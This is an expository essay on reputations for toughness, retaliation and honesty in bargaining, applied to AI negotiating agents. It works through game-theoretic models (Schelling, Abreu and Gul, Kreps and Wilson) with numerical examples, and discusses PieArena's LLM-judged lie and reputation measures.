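# Reputation for Toughness and Reputation for Honesty in AI Bargaining Agents

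## What it means for a negotiator to be known as tough or as honest

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms, as when people buy and sell houses, unions negotiate with employers, or governments negotiate tariffs. Often a party has someone else bargain for it, such as a lawyer, a broker, a diplomat or, lately, a program that uses a large language model to read offers and write replies. The party whose interests are at stake is the principal, whoever bargains on its behalf is the agent, and the party on the other side, or that party's own agent, is the counterpart. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, collected more than 25,000 transcripts of language models negotiating cases from business-school courses, along with 167 sessions in which trained students took part.

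A negotiator that bargains more than once acquires a reputation, meaning what others believe about how it will act, given what they know of its past. Bargaining theory has arguments for why a reputation for holding out can help a negotiator, and others for a reputation for retaliating or for telling the truth. A very small example is enough to show that a negotiator can be both tough and honest, although people commonly expect a hard bargainer to lie a little and an honest one to give in easily.

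### A sale with 40 to divide

A seller can supply an item at a cost of 60, and a buyer values it at 100. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. The deal creates a total gain, or surplus, of 40, and the price determines how they split it. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. At 90, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10, so the seller's share of the surplus is 75%.

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept. In the plain version of the example, neither party has an alternative to the deal, so the reservation prices are 60 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. Usually the parties do have alternatives. A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail, and it can change the reservation price. Business schools call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If a second buyer would pay 70, the seller's reservation price rises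 to 70. If the first buyer can get the same item elsewhere for 95, his falls to 95. The surplus then shrinks to 25, because it counts only what the parties gain over their outside options.

These numbers set a range of possible prices but don't determine a price within it. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at any point in the range, at least one party would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it, so there is "no resting place". The parties reach a deal when one concedes because it thinks the other will not. A negotiator can therefore get a better price by being thought firm.

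Schelling confined his essay to the "distributional" side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other. He set aside the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for changes that help both, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a client by paying cash for a damaged car instead of repairing it. The example can include such gains if the parties also negotiate delivery. Suppose delivery this week instead of next month is worth an extra 15 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra 5. Fast delivery then raises the surplus from 40 to 50, and at a price of 90 each side gains 25, compared with 20 each at a price of 80 with slow delivery. To reach that deal, one party has to mention that fast delivery matters, and the other has to believe it. A buyer who pretends not to care, hoping to get fast delivery free, may end up with the slow deal and the smaller surplus.

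### Reputation as a belief that each act revises

Economists usually model reputation as uncertainty about a player's type. Mailath and Samuelson (2015), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, survey models in which a long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived ones. The long-lived player may be either a "normal" type, who acts in its own interest, or one of several "commitment" types, who always behave in a fixed way. One commitment type, the obstinate type, always makes the same demand and never accepts less.

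Suppose buyers think there is a 10% chance that the seller is an obstinate type who always insists on 90, and suppose an ordinary seller would refuse a lower offer half the time. If the seller refuses a lower offer, Bayes' rule raises the buyers' belief that she is obstinate from 10% to about 18%, because an obstinate seller was certain to refuse and an ordinary one only half as likely to. A second refusal raises it to 31%, and a third to 47%. If buyers then learn that she sold to someone for 75, the belief drops to zero, because an obstinate type would never have done that. An ordinary seller therefore has a motive to imitate the obstinate one, and formal models of stubbornness work out the extent to which she can do so.

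A reputation for honesty follows the same arithmetic but builds more slowly. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, quote Adam Smith's remark that even the most notorious liar tells the truth at least twenty times for each deliberate lie. If Smith is right and a buyer starts out believing there is an even chance that the seller never lies, one statement that turns out true raises that chance to only about 51%, since a liar would probably have told the truth too. One exposed lie reduces it to zero.

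A reputation has to attach to somebody. A car dealer sells for years and can build one, while the typical buyer comes back too rarely. Principals who bargain only once can hire an agent who bargains often and can lend them a reputation for toughness or honesty. Cramton and Dees point to lawyers and auditors, whose record of straight dealing makes a client credible when nobody would otherwise believe them. Schelling's example is the car insurance company, whose threat to sue over an accident is more convincing than a private citizen's because the company has to carry out such threats to keep its standing in later claims. With AI agents it is less clear who bears the reputation. Many principals can run copies of one model under different instructions, so a buyer who has seen a copy hold out at 90 may not be able to tell whether that reflects the model, the instructions or the principal.

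A reputation also requires that others can see what the negotiator did. Schelling noted that a party can stake its bargaining reputation on a demand only if both the opening demand and the final outcome become known. Honesty is often harder to observe than toughness. Everyone in a small market may hear that a sale fell through, but outsiders can hardly ever confirm whether the seller's claim "I'd lose money at 80" was true. Cramton and Dees make the same point about reservation prices generally.

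There must also be a future in which the reputation matters. Cramton and Dees show how likely that future must be with a thought experiment about Metopia, a country of rational people who care only for themselves and feel no guilt. Two honest Metopians get 2 each from a negotiation, two deceivers get 1 each, and a deceiver who meets an honest party gets 3 while the honest party gets nothing. In a one-off negotiation, deceiving is the better choice whatever the other side does. Suppose instead that the same two parties meet again with probability *p* after each round, and that each is honest until it catches the other lying, then deceives in every later round. Honesty earns an expected 2/(1 − *p*) in total. A lie earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. If a lie is detected only with probability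 *d*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*), so if one lie in ten is detected, the parties need at least a 10/11 chance of meeting again.

Metopian honesty depends on the other side's readiness to punish a liar. The calculation also treats the chance of another round as fixed, though a party can choose to leave. Cramton and Dees mention a computer maker that plans to go out of business and keeps selling warranties it will never honour.

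### Tough, vindictive, honest, restrained

Toughness is willingness to risk or accept losing a deal rather than concede. A seller who asks for 90, is offered 85, and lets the buyer leave is tough, and on that occasion her toughness costs her a possible gain of 25.

Retaliation means harming a counterpart for something it did, at some loss to oneself. Suppose the buyer agreed to pay 80 last week and then backed out. He now offers 85, a price the seller would otherwise accept, but she refuses to deal with him. She gives up a gain of 25 to deny him the item. As in the previous case, an offer of 85 ends without a sale, but the tough seller wanted a better price and would have sold at 90, while the retaliating seller is responding to the broken agreement and might refuse 90 too.

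Honesty means not asserting or implying what one believes to be false. It doesn't require disclosing everything.

Restraint means taking less than one could, or declining a tactic that would work, out of regard for the counterpart. The buyer lets slip that he needs the item today and would pay almost anything, and the seller still charges him 80. A seller afraid of losing the sale might also charge 80. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell the two sellers apart, so a restrained bargainer can get a reputation for weakness unless others know that she could have charged more.

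Of these, people most often confuse toughness and honesty, but the two vary independently. Here is the seller in each of the four combinations.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | "My price is 90. For less than that I'd rather not sell." She means it. | "Somebody else has offered me 92, so it's 90 or nothing." Nobody has, but she really will let the buyer go at 89. |
| **Yielding** | "I was hoping for 90, but I don't want to lose you. Call it 75." | "90 is my final offer." She will take 70 if he reaches for the door. |

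The bottom right cell contains the bluff, a threat or claim of firmness that the speaker does not intend to carry out. A bluffer's words are deceptive because she sounds tough but is in fact yielding. Bluffing therefore belongs in the row for yielding negotiators, though some people think of it as the mark of a hard bargainer.

### Silence, lies and final offers

A seller who is asked for the lowest price she would take can say she'd rather not answer and remain honest, because she has asserted nothing false. Cramton and Dees define deception somewhat more broadly, as any deliberate act or omission that aims to create or support a false belief, but on their account too, concealment is deceptive only when it has that aim. They concede that the line between leaving a mistaken person alone and supporting his mistake can be a fine one. In practice, a negotiator under time pressure also finds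 it hard to avoid the question "how soon do you need to close?" without looking evasive. An agent that declines such questions only when the true answer would hurt gives the answer away by declining. It can avoid this by always declining them, which a program can probably do more consistently than a person.

If a seller whose cost is 60 says she can't go below 85 without losing money, she is lying. The usual defence is that everybody talks like this and nobody believes it. Cramton and Dees cite a well-known 1968 article by Carr, which held that business has its own ethics and that these allow a good deal of bluffing. But if buyers gave such claims no weight, sellers would have no reason to make them. Whether a claim is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, whatever professional codes and AI developers' rules permit, and this seller knows that 65 would still leave her a profit.

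To draw this line in practice, Zhu and colleagues had a language model read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and flag the lies. Lies included false statements about one's own BATNA, budget or limits, but not vague phrasing such as "budget is tight", unless it asserted a concrete false rule or number. This rule makes the model's task easier, but it permits some statements that honesty in the fuller sense rules out. For example, a buyer with 100 to spend who calls his budget tight so that the seller will think it is 70 has implied something he knows to be false.

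Inventing a rival bid, the easiest case, is a false statement about the world outside the talks. The same judge also counts made-up approvals, authorities and constraints as lies. The invented bid misstates the seller's outside option. A genuine offer of 85 would give her a gain of 25 if she walked away, whereas in the plain example she would gain nothing. The buyer might find out, for instance by asking to see the offer or by coming back in a week and finding the item still for sale. A seller with a real bid can honestly say the same thing to the same effect.

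It is hard to say whether a seller is being dishonest when he says "This is my final offer" but would go lower. Schelling distinguished deceiving someone about facts from purely tactical deception, in which each side knows everything about the other's finances. Suppose a buyer would pay 20 and the seller knows it, but the buyer announces that he is resolved not to go above 16. If the seller gives in, he may have been fooled, or he may have correctly concluded that the buyer would hold firm. Schelling added that the buyer himself may not know what he would have done if the seller had refused.

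The honesty of a final offer is best judged by what the speaker intends when making it. If the seller already plans to drop to 70, calling 90 final is a bluff and dishonest. If she hasn't decided, she is still claiming more resolve than she has, and I think most listeners who learned of it would feel misled. If she means it, and next week learns that a newer model is about to halve the item's value, she can lower her price without having lied. In every case, though, buyers see a final price that wasn't final. Schelling observed that a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one, which is why a negotiator who backs down needs an excuse the other side will accept. For AI agents, intention has to be judged from whatever record exists. If the principal's instructions set a floor of 70, then "I can't go below 90" contradicts them, and a judge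 can check it. A bare "final offer" names no limit, and it seems to fall outside the kinds of lie that Zhu and colleagues' judge looks for.

A seller who says she will walk away from anything under 90, and means it, is both tough and honest. But walking away from 75 would cost her 15, so the buyer has reason to doubt her. Schelling's remedy is to make the statement true in a way the other side can see. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. After the bet, he is better off without the house than buying it at $16,001, so he can simply tell the seller the truth. This is a commitment, a step that penalizes backing down or makes it impossible. It can fail if the seller pays the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller might also have already bound himself to a minimum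 of $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

### Why a believed threat needs a record

Most negotiators have no such bet to show and must rely on their record. Suppose the seller says that 90 is final. If the buyer accepts, he gains 10. If he refuses, either she walks away and he gets nothing, or she gives way and sells at 75, and he gains 25. If *q* is the chance that she walks away, refusing is worth 25(1 − *q*) to him, so her record must convince him that *q* is at least 60% before he will accept.

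Suppose buyers estimate *q* from what happened when earlier buyers refused a seller's "final" price. Her threat to walk away works if she did so nine times in ten, but fails if she did so only half the time, even when she means it. Cramton and Dees describe the same problem from the listener's position, where a union that cannot tell real warnings of a plant closure from bluffs may have to discount them all. A tough bargainer who relies on announcements therefore depends on her record of doing what she said she would, much as a truthful bargainer does. Schelling came close to this point when he remarked that a bargain's value to one's reputation may depend less on the outcome than on how firmly one kept to the initial position.

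*The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as "cheap talk", messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender, between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. In the model, a state caught bluffing becomes less able to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so states have a reason to save their threats for the disputes they care about. The model is about states, but its logic doesn't seem specific to them.

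Words alone appear to have some influence before a negotiator has a track record. In a laboratory game between defenders and potential entrants, Tingley and Walter found that defenders deterred opponents in early periods by sending threats that had no direct effect on payoffs. Defenders who had made threats also became more eager to fight, as if the threats had given them a reason to follow through.

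The two reputations overlap only partly. A seller can become known as tough without saying anything, by turning down every offer under 90, and buyers then learn nothing about whether her statements are reliable. The tough but deceptive seller in the table invents rival bids but does walk away when she says she will, so buyers could reasonably come to trust her threats while ignoring her factual claims. Toughness therefore draws on an honest negotiator's credibility only when the seller makes statements and doesn't bluff.

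### Honest and greedy

An honest bargainer need not be generous. Suppose a seller whose cost is 60 finds out that the buyer values the item at 100. Without deceiving him, she can ask for 99, refuse to discuss her costs, say truthfully that she won't take less, and keep 39 of the 40 in surplus. A generous seller can also lie. If she feels sorry for a proud buyer, she may falsely tell him the item is slightly damaged and sell it to him for 65, which gives him most of the surplus.

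Models and measurements often build fairness into honesty, which makes it easy to forget that the two are distinct. In the Metopia example, two honest parties reach an outcome that is efficient and also equal, at 2 each, but the equal split is an assumption. Honest talk about delivery dates can help the parties find the surplus of 50 instead of 40, but it doesn't determine whether the price should be 90 or 105.

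The reputation score in *PieArena* mixes toughness and honesty more thoroughly. A language model acting as judge rates each negotiator's suitability for repeat business from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the score is the average. Clear deception caps integrity at 35. Ultimatums that dominate the talks cap collaboration at 35, whether or not the speaker means them. A pleasant liar who scores 35 on integrity and 65 on everything else would average 59, the same as a truthful hard bargainer who scores 35 on collaboration and 65 on everything else. The hard bargainer may well do worse, since the judge also marks down reciprocity for one-sided demands that the speaker calls non-negotiable. A principal who wanted to know whether an agent tells the truth would learn more from the separate count of lies per message that Zhu and colleagues report.

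## How a reputation for stubbornness wins a larger share

Schelling argues that the power to bind oneself is a source of bargaining strength, because a counterpart has little reason to press a negotiator who can't concede. His house buyer did this with an enforceable bet, and public promises can work the same way. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives the example of a union leader who has announced many times that he will step down unless wages rise by 50%, and so can hardly sign for much less.

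When both sides can commit to demands, they can end up with nothing. Pei analyses a game in which each party either stays flexible or gives up a small amount of its payoff to commit to a demand of at least half. A committed party gets its demand from a flexible one, two flexible parties keep an existing division, and two committed parties get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If the existing division is equal, neither party would give up anything to commit to half. Committing to a moderate demand, such as 70%, is worse than tossing a weighted coin between staying flexible and demanding everything, so parties who commit at all demand everything.

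Suppose commitment costs 5% of the surplus. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither party can do better by changing only its own. In the equilibrium where both parties follow the same plan, each demands the whole surplus 90% of the time. Both do so 81% of the time, and the talks then fail. Each party expects to gain 5% of the surplus, whereas the fallback would have given it 50%.

Pei's players can see who is committed, but a buyer who hears "84 or nothing" usually can't tell whether the seller is committed to that price or bluffing. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) bases a theory of bargaining on this uncertainty.

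### Ordinary players who pose as stubborn ones

In their model, two players divide a surplus of 1. Player 1 demands the share *a*₁ and player 2 demands the share *a*₂, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Player 1 is an obstinate type with a small probability *z*₁, and player 2 with a small probability *z*₂. Otherwise the player is ordinary and cares only about getting as much as possible, as soon as possible. Each player knows its own type but only the probability that the other is obstinate.

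The players discount later gains at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂. At a rate of 0.1, a gain loses about a tenth of its value with each unit of time, whether that unit is an hour or a year.

Abreu and Gul call the obstinate types irrational, but their definition exactly fits a program that always demands the same price and rejects every lower one.

Abreu and Gul show that when offers can follow one another quickly, an ordinary seller who has asked for 84 can't expect to come down to 82 and settle there. By moving at all, she shows that she is ordinary, while the buyer may still be obstinate. An ordinary buyer then does best to keep insisting on his own price, since she will expect to end up there and gains nothing by delaying. Abreu and Gul credit the core of this argument to a 1991 textbook by Roger Myerson, which covers the case where only one side might be obstinate. When both might be, an ordinary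 player's choice at any moment is essentially to hold out or to accept the other's demand in full. The result is a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the one that holds out longer wins.

The order and timing of offers do not affect this result, provided both sides can make offers often. But in the standard theory without obstinate types, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two equally patient players split the surplus two to one if one takes twice as long as the other to make a counteroffer, however short both intervals are. A difference in reply speed alone would therefore give two programs unequal deals in Rubinstein's model, but not in Abreu and Gul's.

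### The rate at which players give in

Consider an ordinary player 2 deciding whether to concede now or wait a moment longer. Conceding gives him 1 − *a*₁, which is what player 1's demand leaves. Waiting for a short time d*t* costs him *r*₂(1 − *a*₁)d*t* through delay. But player 1 may give in during that time, and then player 2 gets *a*₂ instead of 1 − *a*₁, an improvement of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. If player 1 gives in at the rate *L*₁, the chance of that is *L*₁d*t*. The cost and the benefit of waiting are equal when

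*L*₁ = *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

In equilibrium, an ordinary player 2's expected gain from waiting must equal his loss from delay. If player 1 conceded more slowly than the rate that makes them equal, he would concede at once. If she conceded faster, he would never concede, and she would gain nothing by holding out. The same reasoning with the players exchanged gives player 2's rate, *L*₂ = *r*₁(1 − *a*₂)/(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1). Each player's rate of conceding therefore depends on the other's impatience.

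If both players demand 0.6 and discount at 0.1, each gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, or a chance of nearly one in five per unit of time.

Only ordinary players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. Suppose the concession rate is 0.2 and others initially think a player is 10% likely to be obstinate. Its reputation rises to 27% after 5 units of time and to 100% after 11.5 units, when every ordinary player would have given in. The time to reach 100% is *T* = −ln(*z*)/*L*, where *z* is the player's initial reputation and *L* is the concession rate. At the same concession rate, a player who starts at 1% takes 23.0 units.

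### Who gives in at the start

Both reputations must reach 100% at the same moment. Suppose player 1's reached 100% first. An ordinary player 2 would then know he was facing an obstinate opponent and concede immediately. An ordinary player 1 would expect this, so shortly beforehand she would stop conceding and wait for him to concede. But then her reputation would not have grown at the steady rate that took it to 100%.

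So the player whose reputation would take longer to build can catch up only by conceding with some probability at the very start. If he doesn't concede, the other player takes this as evidence that he is stubborn, and his reputation jumps. Only one player can have a real chance of conceding at the start. If both did, each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other conceded.

If the prior probability of being stubborn is 0.10 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 2, with demands and discount rates as before, player 2's reputation has to jump from 0.01 to 0.10 when he doesn't concede immediately. By Bayes' rule, his reputation after not conceding is 0.01 divided by the probability that he doesn't concede, so that probability must be 0.1. He therefore concedes immediately with probability 0.9.

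An ordinary player 1 therefore gets 0.6 nine times in ten. In the remaining case she gets 0.4 on average, because she is then indifferent between waiting and conceding. Her expected share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An ordinary player 2 gets 0.40, whether he concedes at the start or later.

If both priors are 0.10, neither player has to catch up and neither concedes at the start. Each expects 0.40, and a fifth of the surplus is lost. Nearly all of that loss comes from waiting, which lasts about 2.4 units of time on average before one player gives in. Failed talks add little to it, because talks fail only when both players are obstinate, which happens one time in a hundred.

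Player 2 gets 0.40 in both cases. Raising his reputation from 0.01 to 0.10 would not increase his share, but it would reduce player 1's from 0.58 to 0.40. He gains only if his reputation becomes stronger than hers. An ordinary player with the weaker reputation therefore has no reason to spend money on closing part of the gap, except perhaps to hurt the other side.

### The same contest in prices

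In the sale with a surplus of 40, a seller who demands 0.6 is asking for a price of 84 and a gain of 24. A buyer who demands the same share is offering 76. If buyers have some reason to think that this seller may never budge, and the buyer has no such reputation, the earlier figures of 0.10 and 0.01 apply. The buyer then pays 84 immediately nine times in ten. The seller's expected gain is 23.2 and the buyer's is 16, and the parties lose the remaining 0.8. Without any obstinate types, equally patient players in Rubinstein's model would trade at about 80 and gain 20 each. The seller's reputation is therefore worth 3.2 to her and costs the buyer 4.

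She might do better by asking for more. The table applies Abreu and Gul's formulas to higher prices, with the buyer still holding to 76. The calculation keeps the seller's prior at 0.10 whatever price she names, which is a generous assumption.

| Seller insists on | Chance that the buyer gives in at once | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 90% | 23.2 | 16 | 0.8 |
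| 88 | 78% | 25.4 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 90 | 60% | 24.4 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 92 | 0% | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Asking a higher price makes the seller's reputation for obstinacy grow more slowly. The buyer loses less by waiting when the price is high, so she can give in more slowly and still keep him waiting. If an ordinary seller would rarely have given in by now, holding out is poor evidence that she is obstinate. At a price of 92, her reputation grows so slowly that her better starting point gives her no advantage. Above 92, she, rather than the buyer, has to give in at the start with some probability.

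In the full model, players choose which of several obstinate types to imitate, each with its own fixed demand. If every ordinary seller imitated the type that insists on 88, buyers would learn very little from that price, so ordinary sellers may ask different prices.

Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose both parties have a prior of 0.10 and the demands are again 84 and 76, but the buyer discounts at 0.2 because he needs the item soon. The seller must now concede twice as fast to keep him willing to wait, so her reputation reaches 100% in half the time. The buyer gives in immediately with probability 0.68, which raises her expected gain from 16 to 21.5, while his stays at 16.

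### When obstinate types are very rare

A reputation for toughness can still matter when almost nobody is obstinate. If the two sides make matching demands and are equally patient, only the ratio of their prior probabilities of being obstinate counts. With a prior of 0.001 for the seller and 0.0001 for the buyer, the buyer still gives in to a price of 84 immediately nine times in ten. At a price of 88, however, priors this low cut the chance that he gives in at once from 78% to zero. When obstinate types are rare, reputations have a long way to grow, so a small difference in how fast they grow can offset the seller's tenfold head start.

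This explains one of Abreu and Gul's main results. If both priors shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, and there are obstinate types for a wide range of demands, delay disappears and each player's share depends only on patience. Player 1 gets *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂) of the surplus. Equally patient parties trade at 80. If the buyer is twice as impatient as the seller, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus and the price is about 86.67. Rubinstein's theory gives the same shares when both sides reply equally fast. A reputation earns more than patience would only if the counterpart thinks there is an appreciable chance that the negotiator is obstinate.

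An earlier paper by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that some surplus is still wasted even as the probability of obstinate types approaches zero. Abreu and Gul attribute the difference from their own result to an exact symmetry in that model, where the parties are equally patient and can imitate only matching demands. If 84 and 76 were the only obstinate prices and both parties had the same prior probability of being obstinate, a fifth of the surplus would be lost however small that probability was. With almost any asymmetry, this loss disappears as the probabilities approach zero.

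### Hidden floors and hidden costs

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types accept nothing below their demand. They also mention an example, credited to a referee, of a softer type that demands a share but would take 80% of it. Suppose buyers think that a seller asking 84 may be a program instructed to accept any gain of at least 19.2, which means any price from 79.20 up. A buyer who is ready to yield will then offer 79.20. The program accepts. An ordinary seller refuses, because the new offer has shown that the buyer is ordinary too, and the two of them will settle at about 80, so she gains nothing by posing as that program. The profitable reputation in this model is for accepting nothing below one's demand, and a counterpart who suspects a lower hidden minimum will test for it.

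The model also assumes that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) instead makes the seller's cost private. Suppose it is either 60 or 80, and the buyer offers 75. A seller whose cost is 80 would lose money by accepting, so she can hold out without bluffing, and in equilibrium she asks for the whole surplus, a price of 100. A seller whose cost is 60 would like to imitate her, but a seller who asks for 100 has to wait before the buyer pays it, and the low-cost seller loses more by waiting because she could have made a good profit at once.

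In this setting, delay can persist even when obstinate types are almost absent. Pei and Vairo find that this happens if and only if the two possible costs are far enough apart and the lower one is likely enough. If the costs are close, the buyer does better by offering a price that both kinds of seller accept immediately.

### Other buyers, courts and closing dates

In the plain example, the buyer can't buy elsewhere. If he can get the same item for 82 from someone else, he will never pay 84, even if he is sure the seller won't move. The more convincing her stubbornness, the sooner he leaves. An ordinary seller who pretends to be stubborn then loses a sale she could have made at 81. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) credits a 2002 paper by Compte and Jehiel with showing that toughness need not help once players have outside options and several possible opponents.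 In markets with many partners, stubborn types constantly face this problem.

Some negotiators can force a decision by going to court or to an arbitrator. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) adds this possibility to Abreu and Gul's model. Some players can support their claim with evidence. They never concede, and they call in the third party as soon as they have collected it. Others have no evidence but can threaten to call in the third party anyway. The counterpart must then either yield or pay for a hearing, where a supported claim beats an unsupported one.

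Being able to threaten a hearing can hurt a player, because others expect her to use the threat soon if she has a good case. Each week without a summons is evidence that she has no case, which works against the reputation she builds by holding out. Ekmekci and Zhang find that when supported claims are very rare and the range of possible demands is wide, a player who can threaten a hearing receives the share given by Abreu and Gul's patience formula, except that the rate at which opportunities to do so arrive replaces her discount rate if it is higher.

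Without a court, a seller and a buyer who both discount at 0.1 would trade at 80. If sellers with real evidence are ready to sue at a rate of 0.3, the seller's share falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or a quarter, and the price falls to 70. Outside this limiting case, the threat to sue can help a player, but only one whose initial reputation is in a middle range. The same reasoning seems to apply to a seller who keeps mentioning a rival bid but never takes it.

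Abreu and Gul's contest has no deadline and ends only when no ordinary player is left. Suppose the item must be sold within 2 units of time, with demands of 84 against 76 and equal priors of 0.10. On the original schedule, each party would have given in by then with a probability of only 33%. Most ordinary players would still be holding out, and at the last moment they would prefer 16 to nothing. But a party who expects a rush of concessions at the deadline has a good reason not to concede just before it. There would probably be a period without concessions and then a rush, with some deals failing because both sides waited too long.

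### One negotiator, several opponents

A negotiator who deals with several counterparts at once can't always be stubborn with one and flexible with another. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central player who bargains in public with two others at the same time. She is either stubborn with both or ordinary with both. If she concedes to one, the other sees that she is ordinary, and in equilibrium she then concedes to him too.

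Suppose our seller has two items and two buyers, with the same 84 and 76 in both negotiations and a discount rate of 0.1 for everyone. Her prior is 0.10. The weak buyer's is 0.01, as before, and the strong buyer's is 0.50, perhaps because he is known for leaving. If the negotiations are private, she expects 23.2 from the weak buyer and 16 from the strong one, or 39.2 in total, compared with 36 if they are public.

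The strong buyer can wait at first, so only the weak buyer and the seller are conceding. Delay now reduces the seller's gain from both sales, while only one buyer might concede. To keep her waiting, the weak buyer must concede at twice the usual rate, 0.4 instead of 0.2. His reputation then grows twice as fast, so to catch up he needs to concede immediately with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. The seller therefore gets less of the early concession that made her reputation valuable. The strong buyer's expected gain also falls, from 22.4 to about 20.8.

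Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove more generally that the central player never gains from such a link. She loses when her reputation lies between those of the other two, and nothing changes when hers is at least as strong as both. If she is the weakest of the three, her total is unaffected, but the stronger opponent loses and the weaker one gains. When she has to concede at the start, the weaker opponent benefits more if the other negotiation has more at stake.

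The seller's disadvantage is no smaller if the second buyer learns only that the first sale has gone through, and not who gave in. An obstinate seller would have been less likely to reach a deal, so the sale makes him think she is less likely to be obstinate. She can then be worse off even when all three start with equal reputations. The same can happen when she meets the buyers one after the other.

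The paper suggests sovereign debt as a parallel, where a government negotiates with several classes of creditors and small holdouts get unusually good terms, but it doesn't test this on data. The result depends on everyone treating the central player as one type across all her negotiations. A firm that uses one AI agent with all its suppliers would come close to meeting this condition if the suppliers compare notes and believe that every copy follows the same policy. If they think each copy has its own instructions, they learn less about the others from one copy's concession.

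### What people did in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran laboratory experiments in which people played Abreu and Gul's game. The subjects first stated their demands. If the demands clashed, they entered a second stage in which either could end the conflict by conceding. The experimenters introduced obstinate types, so subjects knew that an opponent might never concede.

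Subjects behaved according to the model's central mechanism, in which ordinary players imitate obstinate types by making the same demands. Embrey and colleagues also found players they call complementary, who open by demanding only what the obstinate demand leaves over. If the obstinate demand were 60%, such a player would ask for 40%. This makes sense for someone who expects to give in eventually, since conceding early avoids losses from delay.

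The subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. Both reduce the surplus left to divide. In the symmetric version of the model, two equally reputable players who each demand 60% lose about a fifth of the surplus, and two who each demand 75% lose about half. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser read the results as a sign that people bring some obstinacy of their own into the laboratory, beyond what the experimenters introduced. That would explain the longer conflicts, but so would subjects overestimating their chances of outlasting the other side.

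Outside the laboratory the evidence is less direct. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2020 study of eBay's Best Offer system, where buyers and sellers haggle by exchanging offers. Only about a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many ended without a deal, some after a long delay. With priors of 0.10, Abreu and Gul's model predicts that only one negotiation in a hundred will fail. Either obstinate types are much more common on eBay than those priors assume, or the model leaves out something that matters there. For example, there may often have been no price that both buyer and seller would accept, in which case the failures are little evidence of stubbornness.

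## How a reputation for retaliation deters others

A stubborn negotiator tries to get more from its current counterpart, whereas one that retaliates gives something up to hurt that counterpart. Any profit from retaliating has to come later, mostly from others who hear about it. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used the example of a chain store to argue that this profit cannot exist among rational players who know everything about each other's interests.

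### Why the chain should never fight

A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, he earns nothing and the chain earns 2 there. If he opens and the chain shares the market with him, he earns 0.5 and the chain earns 0. If the chain starts a price war, he loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

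Selten argued that the chain would share the market in every town, although fighting in town 1 seems an obvious way to frighten the other 19 rivals. He reasoned backward from town 20, where there is nobody left to frighten. The chain shares the market there, and the rival, who can work this out, opens. In town 19 a price war would cost the chain 1 and change nothing in town 20, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1, so the chain earns nothing anywhere.

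Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find it strange that even if the chain had fought every previous rival, the next one would still expect it to share the market. They trace this result to the assumption that the chain's preference for sharing is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

### A one-in-ten chance that the chain likes to fight

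Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose instead that the rivals think there is a small chance, say 10%, that this chain does better by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because its managers enjoy it. An ordinary chain can then imitate one that likes to fight. If it ever shares a market, the rivals learn that it is ordinary, and every later rival opens a store.

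A rival gains *b*, here 0.5, when the chain shares the market, and loses 1 − *b* in a price war. He opens only if he thinks the chance of a war is below *b*. If he opens and a war follows, the belief that the chain likes fighting must at least double, because he had thought the chance of a war was at most 0.5. Working back from the last town, Kreps and Wilson find that with *n* towns left, counting the present one, the rival stays out if the current belief is above *b* to the power *n*, and opens if it is below.

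A belief of 0.10 is below the third power of 0.5 (0.125) but above the fourth (0.0625), so rivals stay out as long as at least four towns are left. In a series of 20 towns, they stay out of the first 17.

The rival in town 18 opens. An ordinary chain fights him one time in three, so the total chance of a war is 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 40%, and the rival expects to gain 0.1 by opening. If the chain fights, rivals' belief that it likes fighting rises to 25%. The rival in town 19 is then indifferent between opening and staying out, and stays out half the time. Fighting loses the chain 1 but gives it an even chance of earning 2 in town 19, so an ordinary chain is equally willing to fight or share.

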